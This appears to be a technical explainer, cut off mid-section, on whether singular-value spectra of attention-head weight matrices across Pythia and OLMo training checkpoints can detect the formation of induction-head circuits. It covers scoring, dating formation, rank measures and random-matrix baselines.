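# Detecting circuit formation from weight spectra across training checkpoints

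## Induction heads, weight matrices and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers whose behaviour depends on large matrices of numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly at each of many thousands of steps to improve the predictions. Nobody designs what the weights end up computing, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards. In some cases they have isolated a circuit, a small group of components that together carry out a recognisable algorithm.

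The best-known example of circuit formation involves the induction head, a component that continues a repeated pattern by copying whatever followed it earlier. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described it in a two-layer model in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads appear abruptly and early in training, in models of every size they examined that had more than one layer. Researchers usually determine when this happens by running checkpoints from many points in training on text and observing what the model's components do. They can also compute properties of the weight matrices from the same checkpoints without running the model, but do those properties change when the circuit forms?

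### An attention head as two matrices

A transformer keeps a vector of $d_{model}$ numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The attention heads in a layer move information from one position to another. Each head has four weight matrices. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, the query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have shape $d_{head} \times d_{model}$, and the output matrix $W_O$ has shape $d_{model} \times d_{head}$. The head dimension $d_{head}$ is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of $d_{model}$.

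At a given position, $W_Q$ maps the residual vector to a short query vector, and $W_K$ maps the residual vectors at that position and all earlier ones to keys. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and a softmax converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one. $W_V$ maps the residual vector at each of these positions to a value vector. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream.

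Written out, the score between a destination vector $x_i$ and a source vector $x_j$ is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, and what the head writes after attending to $x_j$ alone is $W_O W_V x_j$. The four matrices therefore matter only through two products:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes. The products are also safer to measure than the factors, because multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $R$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $R$ can change both factors considerably while leaving every attention score the same. Many models, including Pythia, encode position by rotating queries and keys before the dot product. In these models, the plain QK product gives the exact score only when the query and key are at the same position.

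Both products have shape $d_{model} \times d_{model}$, but their rank, the number of independent directions in their output, cannot exceed $d_{head}$ because each product first reduces its input to $d_{head}$ numbers. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released a set of open models for studying training. Pythia-160M has a width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, so its head dimension is 64. A QK product in this model has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64, out of a possible 768. In Pythia-1B, which has a width of 2,048 and 8 heads per layer, the limit is 256. A head may not need its full rank, and *SVD-Attention* (2026) investigates how much of it real inputs use.

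### The induction circuit on four tokens

At the fourth position of the sequence A B C A, the model predicts the fifth token. If the sequence is repeating, the right prediction is B.

In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, the head attends to position 1, and its OV circuit writes information about A into the residual stream at position 2, which then encodes both B and the fact that A came before it. Position 3 likewise encodes C and the fact that B came before it.

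In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the token at position 4, which is A. Its keys read from the directions the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 encodes "preceded by A". This key matches the query, so position 2 receives most of the attention. Position 1 also contains an A, but no A precedes it, so its key does not match. The induction head's OV circuit then copies the B from position 2, raising the model's score for B as the next token.

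The two heads are linked by K-composition, meaning that the later head computes its keys from the earlier head's output. The earlier head must finish before the later one can use its output, which explains why Olsson and colleagues saw no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. Other arrangements are possible. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines models that fill in masked tokens. In these models, the position to be predicted has no visible token of its own from which to build a query, and the earlier head helps build the query as well as the key.

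The mechanism does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues checked this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which lacks the statistical patterns of ordinary text, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

### Singular values

A matrix takes in a vector and gives out another, stretching some directions and shrinking others. Singular value decomposition finds those directions and the amount of stretch along each. Consider

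$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(x, y)$ into $(3y, x)$. Apply it to every vector of length one, which together make a circle, and the outputs trace an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 1. Those two lengths are the singular values of $M$. The full decomposition, $M = U \Sigma V^T$, lists the singular values in $\Sigma$, the input directions in $V$ and the output directions in $U$. Here the vertical input direction becomes horizontal and three times as long, and the horizontal one becomes vertical and keeps its length.

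If we replace the 1 in $M$ with 0, the second singular value becomes zero, so the matrix maps the plane onto a line and has rank one. If we replace it with 0.01 instead, the rank is still two, but the outputs lie almost entirely along one direction. Researchers therefore often prefer to the rank a count of directions that gives small singular values little weight, such as the effective rank.

Each singular value of a QK product has a query direction and a key direction. When the value is large, the attention score rises steeply if the destination vector has a component along the query direction and the source vector has one along the key direction. The weight spectrum is the list of singular values without these directions.

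That loss matters because the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has the same singular values as $M$ but sends each axis to itself, whereas $M$ swaps the axes. In an OV circuit, this would be the difference between copying a token and turning it into another one. Eigenvalues, which exist only for square matrices, distinguish the two cases. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. The eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for the diagonal matrix, but $+\sqrt{3}$ and $-\sqrt{3}$ for $M$. Elhage and colleagues therefore used eigenvalues to look for copying.

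K-composition also can't be determined from singular values alone. Rotating the key-side directions of an induction head's QK product until they no longer line up with what the previous-token head writes would break the circuit but leave every singular value unchanged. The spectrum of a single matrix can therefore reflect the circuit's formation only if training changes the singular values while it aligns the directions, and whether training does that is an empirical question.

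The eigenvalues can be computed quickly because the nonzero eigenvalues of a product $AB$ equal those of $BA$. This let Elhage and colleagues work with 64 by 64 matrices instead of the full 50,000 by 50,000 product. This identity does not hold for singular values, though they can also be computed efficiently by other methods. One diagram in their paper contained an error because a library applied a similar shortcut to a matrix norm, which depends on the singular values.

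### Checkpoints and the public suites

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one step of training. A series of checkpoints can provide evidence about how an ability developed that the final model alone cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives induction heads as an example. Disabling one in the final model shows that the model depends on it, but not whether its formation produced the model's ability to use a long context. Using checkpoints, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads and this ability appeared in the same window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement in using context shifted to that time too.

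The timing varies between training set-ups. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the onset depends on the batch size $B$ (sequences per step) and the context length $C$ (tokens per sequence), with no significant effect of model size. Their fitted formula for the number of tokens at onset is

$$N = e^{13.26} \, B^{0.63} \, C^{0.38}.$$

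At Pythia's batch size of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 0.8 billion tokens corresponds to roughly step 390 of 143,000. Watching the circuit form therefore requires weights from the first one per cent of training, and public suites differ greatly in how many checkpoints they have from that period. For Pythia, Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, with the early ones close together. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia with OLMo and OLMoE, two open model families whose published checkpoints begin much later. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, has since repeated the start of one run and released the checkpoints as *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained a small Pythia model for *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, saving checkpoints much more often.

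| Models | Checkpoints early in training | Tokens seen by the first one after step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 | 2 million |
| OLMo 1B (0724) | from step 1,000 | 2 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | from step 5,000 | 20 billion |
| OLMo 2 1B, repeated start | every 1,000 steps from 0 to 37,000 | 2 billion |
| Pythia-160M, retrained | every 10 steps to 100, every 50 to 3,000, every 200 to 10,000 | 20 million |

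Xu found induction heads already in place at OLMoE's earliest checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo 2, where the copying of a repeated label was already present at step 10,000, the earliest checkpoint it examined. Aoyama and colleagues judged Pythia the only available family with early enough checkpoints. The repeated OLMo 2 run weakens that judgement but doesn't overturn it, because its checkpoints are about two billion tokens apart and induction heads could form entirely between two of them.

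The public Pythia suite has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, which is when induction heads first appear in Pythia-1B. No head passed Xu's threshold for an induction head at step 512, but the strongest head scored two and a half times the threshold at step 1,000. Dahiya and Blondin retrained their model because the 1,000-step spacing was too coarse for a different early transition, a temporary dip below chance on a task about who receives an object. Their run has checkpoints every 50 steps across the gap, but its loss differs from the public model's by 0.287 at step 1,000, compared with at most 0.056 from step 2,000 on, so a transition may not occur at exactly the same step in both runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) helps measure variation between runs by adding nine training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, all with the full 154 checkpoints.

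### Coincidence, lead and specificity

For a given circuit, spectral quantity and training run with saved checkpoints, the question is whether the quantity changes before, during or after the circuit's formation, and whether it changes only then. We need to specify which heads count as the circuit, because membership changes during training. Xu found that the two strongest induction heads in OLMoE at 20 billion tokens had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. Even with the heads fixed, the question combines three claims that need different evidence.

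Coincidence means that the quantity changes during the formation window. This is the easiest claim to establish and the least informative, because so much else changes at the same time. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the unembedding matrix, which converts the final residual vector into a score for each possible next token. In three Pythia models, this matrix reorganises most between about step 512 and step 1,600, which overlaps with when induction heads appear in Pythia-1B. A spectral change at step 1,000 could therefore come from either process, or from neither.

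A quantity leads the behavioural score if it changes first. The apparent size of the lead depends heavily on checkpoint spacing. Xu found that a spectral measure of one Pythia-1B head's outputs jumped from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's induction score passed the threshold only at 6.3 billion tokens, an apparent twelvefold lead. But the comparison included no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, and at least one head in the same model had passed the threshold by step 1,000. With more closely spaced checkpoints, the lead could shrink to fourfold or less.

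A quantity is specific if it changes when this circuit forms and not otherwise. Xu's measure is not specific, because it also rises for heads that go on to attend mainly to the first token of the text, and ranking heads by its total over training puts several other kinds ahead of the induction heads. The measure is computed from activations on 2,000 synthetic sequences, so it needs data, but one computed from weights could have the same problem. An observer who sees a change in a leading but non-specific quantity can tell that something is forming, but not what. A quantity that is specific but doesn't lead could still be used to date the circuit in old checkpoints, but not to warn that it is about to form.

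Although a behavioural test for induction heads exists and works, a data-free signal is useful mostly for circuits that have no such test. Researchers could write the induction test only after they knew what induction heads do, whereas computing a spectrum requires no guess about the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues point out that harmful abilities might also arrive abruptly, and nobody may have the right prompts ready to detect them. He and colleagues found that early in training the hidden states already encode information, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, that the half-trained unembedding matrix does not yet express. This distorts dates inferred from a model's outputs, and a data-free signal avoids the problem. Their method needs only the weights saved at each checkpoint, and it did locate a developmental window, but it fits a learned dictionary of directions to the matrix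 and so uses far more than the singular values.

The argument against relying on weights is that they show what a head could do with any input but reveal little about which inputs it receives. This limitation is serious in a deep model, because the vectors reaching a head have already passed through many layers, including the nonlinear ones between attention layers. Olsson and colleagues had an eigenvalue test for induction heads from earlier work on two-layer models, but they judged weight analysis much more complicated in larger models and instead defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens.

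## When an induction head counts as formed

To say that a weight spectrum changed before an induction head formed, we need a date for when the head formed. There is no obvious date, because the attention pattern builds up over many steps and the heads that show it first are often not the ones that show it at the end. Published dates for Pythia range from about 0.8 to 6 billion tokens, mostly because studies use different measures and checkpoints.

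### Scoring heads and models

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by two behaviours: prefix matching, which is attending to the right token in a repeated random sequence, and copying, which is raising that token's logit. Heads do both to varying degrees, so each behaviour has its own score.

The prefix-matching score is an average attention weight. Aoyama and colleagues compute it on a random sequence of $n$ tokens followed by an exact copy of itself, usually with $n = 50$:

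$$\text{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} a_h(i,\; i-n+1),$$

where $a_h(i, j)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from position $i$ to position $j$. If the sequence is A B C A B C, then $n = 3$, and the formula takes the attention from position 4, the second A, to position 2, which holds B. A head that always put all its attention in the right place would score 1.

To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to find how much the head raises or lowers each token's logit. They subtract the mean, set negative values to zero and calculate the attended token's share of the remaining total. They then rescale this share to run from −1 to 1.

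Prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit, and a head can do one without the other. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps with translation and scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in a conventionally trained model suppressed the correct token. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, got worse results from a probe of prefix matching alone than from one that covered the whole head. Most published formation dates are still based on the attention pattern. It is reasonable to compare those dates with the spectrum of a QK product, but a change in an OV product should be compared with copying.

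The in-context-learning score describes the whole model. It is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts:

$$\text{ICL} = L_{500} - L_{50}.$$

Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. Later tokens are easier to predict because more text precedes them, so the score is normally negative. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context.

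Ablation removes a head and measures how much worse the model performs. Olsson and colleagues ran the model once to record every attention pattern, then again with the head's output set to zero and the recorded patterns held fixed. This isolates what the head contributes to the content that later heads move. But it misses most of what a previous-token head does for induction, because that head changes where the induction head attends, and the recorded patterns preserve that change.

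### The bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, most of them small, with one to six layers. They trained the small models for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved a snapshot every 50 steps, or 200 per model. Six larger models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, mostly at step numbers that double each time.

As the prefix-matching scores rose sharply, the size of the in-context-learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. The training loss had a bump, a stretch where it fell more steeply than just before or after. This was the only non-convex part of the curve, and the one-layer model had no bump. Olsson and colleagues call the whole event a phase change.

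*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* examined which predictions changed during training, using the first paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel. The models got better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would produce both effects.

The phase change came at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models, while Olsson and colleagues give a general range of 2.5 to 5 billion. Its timing is less precise in the larger models because the snapshots are far apart. In those with up to 16 layers, consecutive snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one is within the general range. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that curves rising together are weaker evidence when there are only 15 points.

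Their architectural experiment helps to rule out a coincidence. In the small models, the learning-rate warm-up ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window, and could in principle have set off the change. They trained new models on the same schedule but let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1},$$

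where $\alpha$ is a number the head learns and $\sigma$ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", the key at a position carries information about the preceding token without help from an earlier head. One-layer models now went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it sooner. The warm-up alone therefore can't explain the date. The result also suggests that ordinary models spend part of the time before the bump building the link between the two heads, though Olsson and colleagues tried the modification only in models with one or two layers.

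In small attention-only models, ablation showed that induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context-learning score from the start of the phase change onwards. The team ran no ablations on the six larger models. In those models, the bump may reflect a broader change, such as the model learning to combine layers in general, and induction heads may be only one result of it. A spectral change that coincides with the bump in a large model may therefore not come from the induction circuit.

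### Several dates for Pythia

Researchers need a rule to choose the point on the rising curve at which an induction head counts as formed. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and choose the point where the first two meet. Others use the steepest point or the point where the curve first crosses a threshold, both of which normally come later.

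The step at which an induction head counts as formed also depends on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues fitted separate formulas for when prefix matching starts to rise and when the model's accuracy at completing a repeated sequence does. At Pythia's batch size and context length, the formulas predict that accuracy starts to rise only about 40 steps after prefix matching. For a batch of 16 sequences of 128 tokens, they predict about 10,000 steps for prefix matching and 48,000 for accuracy. Accuracy lags because it counts only the top-ranked token, so the correct token can climb from last place among 50,257 candidates to second without improving it.

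Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, dated the formation of induction heads in seven Pythia models to around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. They averaged the induction score, a version of prefix matching, over the top 2 per cent of heads. Xu counts induction heads as formed when at least three heads give the correct position 50 times as much attention as a uniform baseline, which happens at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia-1B.

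The later date is mainly due to the gap between steps 512 and 3,000 in Xu's main comparison. At least one head had passed by step 1,000, but Xu doesn't say how many heads were above 50 at that step, so the third head could have passed at any point in that gap.

| What the date marks in Pythia | Where it falls | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the rise in prefix matching, from the fitted formula | about step 400 | 0.8 |
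| Sharp rise in the average score of the top 2 per cent of heads | around step 1,000 | 2.1 |
| First head above 50 times the baseline, Pythia-1B | between steps 512 and 1,000 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Third head above 50 times the baseline, Pythia-1B | between steps 512 and 3,000 | 1.1 to 6.3 |

These dates are compatible. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints, fewer than Xu, so their position mattered more than their number. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the spacing of the public suite, which led Dahiya and Blondin to retrain Pythia-160M, also obscured the induction transition in Pythia-14M. The paper's researchers retrained that model too, saving it every 100 steps for the first 20,000. They could then see that induction scores started to rise just before a measure of how strongly repeated tokens influence one another did. Here too, the new run's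 dates may not carry over exactly to the public model.

### A later kind of in-context learning

"In-context learning" also refers to picking up a task from examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of each word. Some heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector, which can make a model perform the task without useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt looked for these heads by giving the model prompts with shuffled answers and replacing one head's output with its average over prompts with correct answers. A head scores highly if this restores the model's preference for the right answer.

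Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 in Pythia, or 34 billion tokens, and kept strengthening until the end of training. They barely overlap with induction heads. In seven of the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, the top 2 per cent of each kind had no head in common. In models above a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads substantially reduced few-shot accuracy, while removing induction heads but sparing the top function-vector heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. However, the score based on the 500th and 50th tokens depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. This gap was smaller in larger models.

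A study that dates "in-context learning" by task accuracy may therefore be following a different set of heads from one that uses Olsson and colleagues' score, though the two sets can overlap. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. If the spectrum of such a head shifts around step 16,000, the head is probably changing roles, well after its induction pattern formed.

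### Heads that leave the circuit

Xu measured how much the set of heads in the induction circuit changes during training in Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, using ten or fewer checkpoints for each. Xu tested every head on synthetic sequences at each checkpoint, then compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did with those that passed at the end of training. The overlap (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu moved the threshold from 30 to 100 times the baseline.

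These circuits are small, so one or two heads can change the overlap a lot. OLMo's final circuit has three heads and no early member dropped out, so an overlap of a third means one head was there at first and two joined later. Pythia and OLMoE did lose strong heads. One of Pythia's two leading heads fell from 164 times the baseline at 6.3 billion tokens to roughly the threshold by the end, while a head that was not in the circuit at first rose to 113 times the baseline. Xu had only one training run of each model, and which heads join or drop out probably varies between runs.

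The heads that left Pythia's circuit became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. When Xu ablated three of them together at the earlier checkpoint, accuracy on the synthetic task fell by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, ablating them had no more effect than ablating random heads from the same layers.

OLMoE's two strongest early heads became duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token rather than the token after it. One head's induction score fell from 156 times the baseline to 1 times, but removing the head at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. Removing a duplicate-token head that had never shown the induction pattern lowered it by 3.2 points. The model's accuracy on the task was only 4 to 5 per cent by then, so these losses are proportionally large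 but noisy.

Xu explains this by saying that finding the earlier occurrence of the current token is a step in induction. The standard circuit has no such step, because the induction head matches the current token directly against what the previous-token head wrote. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2, where one head finds the earlier copy and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. This circuit needs position information in the residual stream, and OLMoE doesn't explicitly add any. The ablations show that the duplicate-token heads contribute to the task, but they don't show how.

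These changes make it harder to follow a head's spectrum through all of training. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between 117 and 264 billion tokens, long after the first induction heads appeared. A late spectral change could mean that a head has become a sink, and averaging over a layer would mix such changes with those from newly formed induction heads.

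### Attention patterns and their effects

A head can also show its characteristic pattern before it affects predictions, or affect them before it shows the pattern. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, took heads grouped by their role at the end of training and ablated each group at earlier checkpoints. In the "closure" test, Xu checked whether this did more damage than ablating random groups of the same size, using five random groups.

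In OLMo at 2 billion tokens, the future sink heads had no preference for the first token, but removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. The effect on loss was unremarkable. In Pythia-1B at step 512, the future previous-token heads already had a strong pattern, 74 times the baseline, but removing them did no harm. The contrast is more between kinds of head than between models, because Pythia's future sink heads also mattered at step 1,000, before their pattern was clear.

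Ablation detects any contribution to the prediction, so the OLMo result may mean that these heads had another function at 2 billion tokens and later lost it. The Pythia result fits the order in which the induction circuit has to form, since at step 512 the previous-token heads were writing information that no induction head yet used. Xu leaves the cause open and did not run this test on induction heads. These results are still a good reason to date the two heads of the circuit separately, because a spectral change in the previous-token head could come well before the induction pattern and still belong to the same circuit.

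### Fixing the comparison

A claim about timing must specify the model and training run, the heads, the behavioural measure and the rule for choosing a formation step from each curve. The rule must be the same for the spectrum and the behaviour. Suppose a spectral quantity rose in exact proportion to the prefix-matching score in Pythia. If we dated the quantity by the start of its rise, at about step 400, and the head by when its score crossed a high threshold, near step 1,000, the quantity would seem to lead by 600 steps even though the two rose together.

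The choice of heads can also bias the result. If we pick heads from the final circuit and trace them back through earlier checkpoints, we miss heads that formed and later dropped out, and heads whose spectra changed in the same way without induction ever appearing. To test whether a signal is specific to induction, we have to compute it for every head and check how often it appears in heads that never become induction heads.

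Finally, each date is an interval between two checkpoints. In the public Pythia-1B checkpoints, if a spectral change first appears at step 512, after being absent at step 256, and the head crosses the threshold between steps 512 and 1,000, then the spectral change came first, but its lead could be anywhere from almost zero to 744 steps. If both changes first appear at step 1,000, their order is unknown. The full formation window, from the start of the rise to near the plateau, is more informative than a single date because it shows whether the spectrum changed before the behaviour started to change or only before the behaviour finished changing.

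## How a weight spectrum is measured, and against what baseline

A QK product in Pythia-160M has at most 64 nonzero singular values. Researchers reduce them to one number per checkpoint to compare them with a formation window. They use several formulas, and the same change in a matrix can lower one result by 2 per cent and another by almost 90 per cent.

### Four ways to count directions

Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_k$ be the nonzero singular values. The effective rank treats each value's share of the total as a probability and takes the exponential of the entropy:

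$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, use this definition and credit it to Roy and Vetterli (2007). Three other counts start from shares of the squared values, $q_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. One is the same entropy formula with $q_i$ in place of $p_i$. The other two are

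$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{q_1} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

If all $k$ values are equal, each formula gives $k$. Otherwise the formulas can give very different counts of directions for the same matrix. For singular values of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first value's share of the total is one half and each of the others' is one eighth, so the effective rank is exactly 4. After squaring, the first value's share is 80 per cent, and the entropy formula gives 2.18. The participation ratio is 400/260, or 1.54, and the stable rank is 20/16, or 1.25.

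The four counts always come in this order, apart from ties, because each formula gives small values less weight than the one before. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes a family of such counts with an adjustable exponent. Applied to the squared values, the family gives the entropy version at an exponent of 1 and the participation ratio at 2. As the exponent grows, the count approaches the stable rank.

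When a head learns one strong direction, its stable rank can fall much more than its effective rank. Suppose a head has 64 equal singular values and one of them triples. That value's share of the total rises only from 1/64 to 3/66, so the effective rank falls from 64 to 62.8, while the stable rank falls from 64 to 8. But once one direction dominates, the stable rank is a poor guide to the rest of the spectrum. If a head has one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, and 32 of the small ones drop to zero, the effective rank falls from 53 to 23 while the stable rank falls only from 1.6 to 1.3.

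All four counts ignore scale. Doubling every entry of a QK product doubles the attention scores and makes the head attend more sharply, but none of the counts changes. A head could strengthen its induction pattern this way, and also tracking the matrix's norm or largest singular value would detect the change.

### One name for several quantities

Papers don't use these names consistently. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) defines "effective rank" as the participation ratio, which would give 1.54 for the five values above instead of 4.0. *MLoRA* (2026) distinguishes the two and calls the participation ratio the "energy participation ratio". Mehendale and Chopra also track a "spectral IPR" (inverse participation ratio), but compute it as the sum of $p_i^4$. For $k$ equal values this gives $1/k^3$, whereas the reciprocal of the participation ratio gives $1/k$.

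"Eigenvalue" is ambiguous too. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a work in progress, uses the word for the squared singular values of the QK product, as is common in random-matrix theory. These are the eigenvalues of the product multiplied by its own transpose, so they are never negative, whereas the eigenvalues of the QK product itself can be negative or complex.

The same formulas also apply to data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes an effective rank and a participation ratio for the covariance of text embeddings, which requires running a model on text. A report that "effective rank fell at step 1,000" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names both the formula and the matrix.

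### Which matrix to measure

For a single head, the candidates are $W_Q$, $W_K$ and their product. The product is the safer choice, since any invertible matrix $R$ applied to the two factors in opposite ways cancels out:

$$(R W_Q)^T (R^{-T} W_K) = W_Q^T R^T R^{-T} W_K = W_Q^T W_K.$$

Suppose $W_Q$ has 64 equal singular values, and $R$ multiplies one of its 64 output dimensions by 10. The stable rank of $W_Q$ drops from 64 to 1.6, but $W_K$ shrinks in the same dimension, so the product of the two doesn't change. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, checked this invariance numerically with random choices of $R$, and the eigenvalues of the product stayed the same to about 14 decimal places. The OV product is also unchanged when $R$ is applied to $W_V$ and its inverse to $W_O$.

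The product's spectrum also depends on how the two factors' singular directions align, which their separate spectra don't show. If both factors have singular values of 3 and 1, the product has singular values of 9 and 1 when their strong directions align, but 3 and 3 when the strong direction of each aligns with the weak direction of the other. Training could therefore change the product's spectrum considerably without changing either factor's. In the trained models that *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* examines, the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ remain close to a Gaussian distribution, while the entries of the product have much heavier tails.

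It isn't necessary to decompose the full 768 by 768 product. *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models* gives a shortcut that starts from the decomposition of each factor. With $W_Q = U_Q \Sigma_Q V_Q^T$ and $W_K = U_K \Sigma_K V_K^T$,

$$W_Q^T W_K = V_Q \bigl(\Sigma_Q U_Q^T U_K \Sigma_K\bigr) V_K^T.$$

The outer matrices don't stretch anything, so the 64 by 64 matrix in brackets has all the nonzero singular values of the product.

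Some studies instead measure one large query matrix that contains every head in a layer. This is convenient, but it mixes the heads, so a change in one head out of 12 may be hard to see.

### Layer normalisation and rotary positions

In Pythia, the residual stream passes through layer normalisation before it reaches a head. This step subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Doubling one gain has the same effect on the attention scores as doubling the matching column of both $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so a change in the gains can change the head's behaviour while its own matrices stay fixed.

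Li therefore folds the normalisation into the product. With the gains on the diagonal of a matrix $\Gamma$, and with $C$ the matrix that subtracts the mean, the folded product is

$$M = C\, \Gamma\, W_Q^T W_K\, \Gamma\, C.$$

The folded matrix excludes any query and key biases, as well as the division by the standard deviation, which depends on the input. All the heads in a layer share the same gains, so if every folded spectrum in the layer shifts at once, the cause may be the gains rather than the heads.

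Rotary position encoding is harder to deal with. It groups dimensions of the query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Li's Pythia models rotate a quarter of the dimensions in this way, and Llama 3 rotates all of them. For a source token $\Delta$ positions before the destination, let $q_1, q_2$ and $k_1, k_2$ be the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ that belong to one pair, and let $\theta$ be its rotation per position. The pair contributes

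$$\cos(\Delta\theta)\,\bigl(q_1^T k_1 + q_2^T k_2\bigr) + \sin(\Delta\theta)\,\bigl(q_1^T k_2 - q_2^T k_1\bigr)$$

to the matrix that determines the score. At $\Delta = 0$ the sine is zero, which leaves exactly the pair's contribution to the plain, or static, product. The second bracket never appears in the static product. A head with only $q_1$ and $k_2$ different from zero would have a static product of zero and a singular value count of nothing, yet at the fastest rotation, one radian per position, it would reach 84 per cent of its maximum score on the previous token.

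The missing term matters in real heads. When Li removed it from one previous-token head in Pythia-410M, the loss on an induction task rose from 0.52 to 2.24. The product's invariance is also less reassuring here, because most choices of $R$ disturb the rotations and so change the head's scores at every distance except zero. In one control, Li shuffled which dimensions formed pairs and how fast they rotated, which left the static product unchanged but would make the head attend differently. One remedy that still needs no data is to include the rotation and compute the spectrum at a chosen distance, such as one token for a previous-token head.

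### What an untrained head looks like

Random matrices don't have equal singular values, so an effective rank below the maximum is not in itself a sign of learning. Mehendale and Chopra's untrained 128 by 194 matrix had an effective rank of 114.6, below the maximum of 128.

For one random matrix, the standard baseline is the Marchenko–Pastur law. Take an $n \times m$ matrix with $n \le m$ and independent entries of mean zero and variance $1/m$, and let $c = n/m$. As the matrix grows, its singular values $x$ fill the range from $1 - \sqrt{c}$ to $1 + \sqrt{c}$, with density

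$$\rho(x) = \frac{\sqrt{4c - (x^2 - 1 - c)^2}}{\pi c x}.$$

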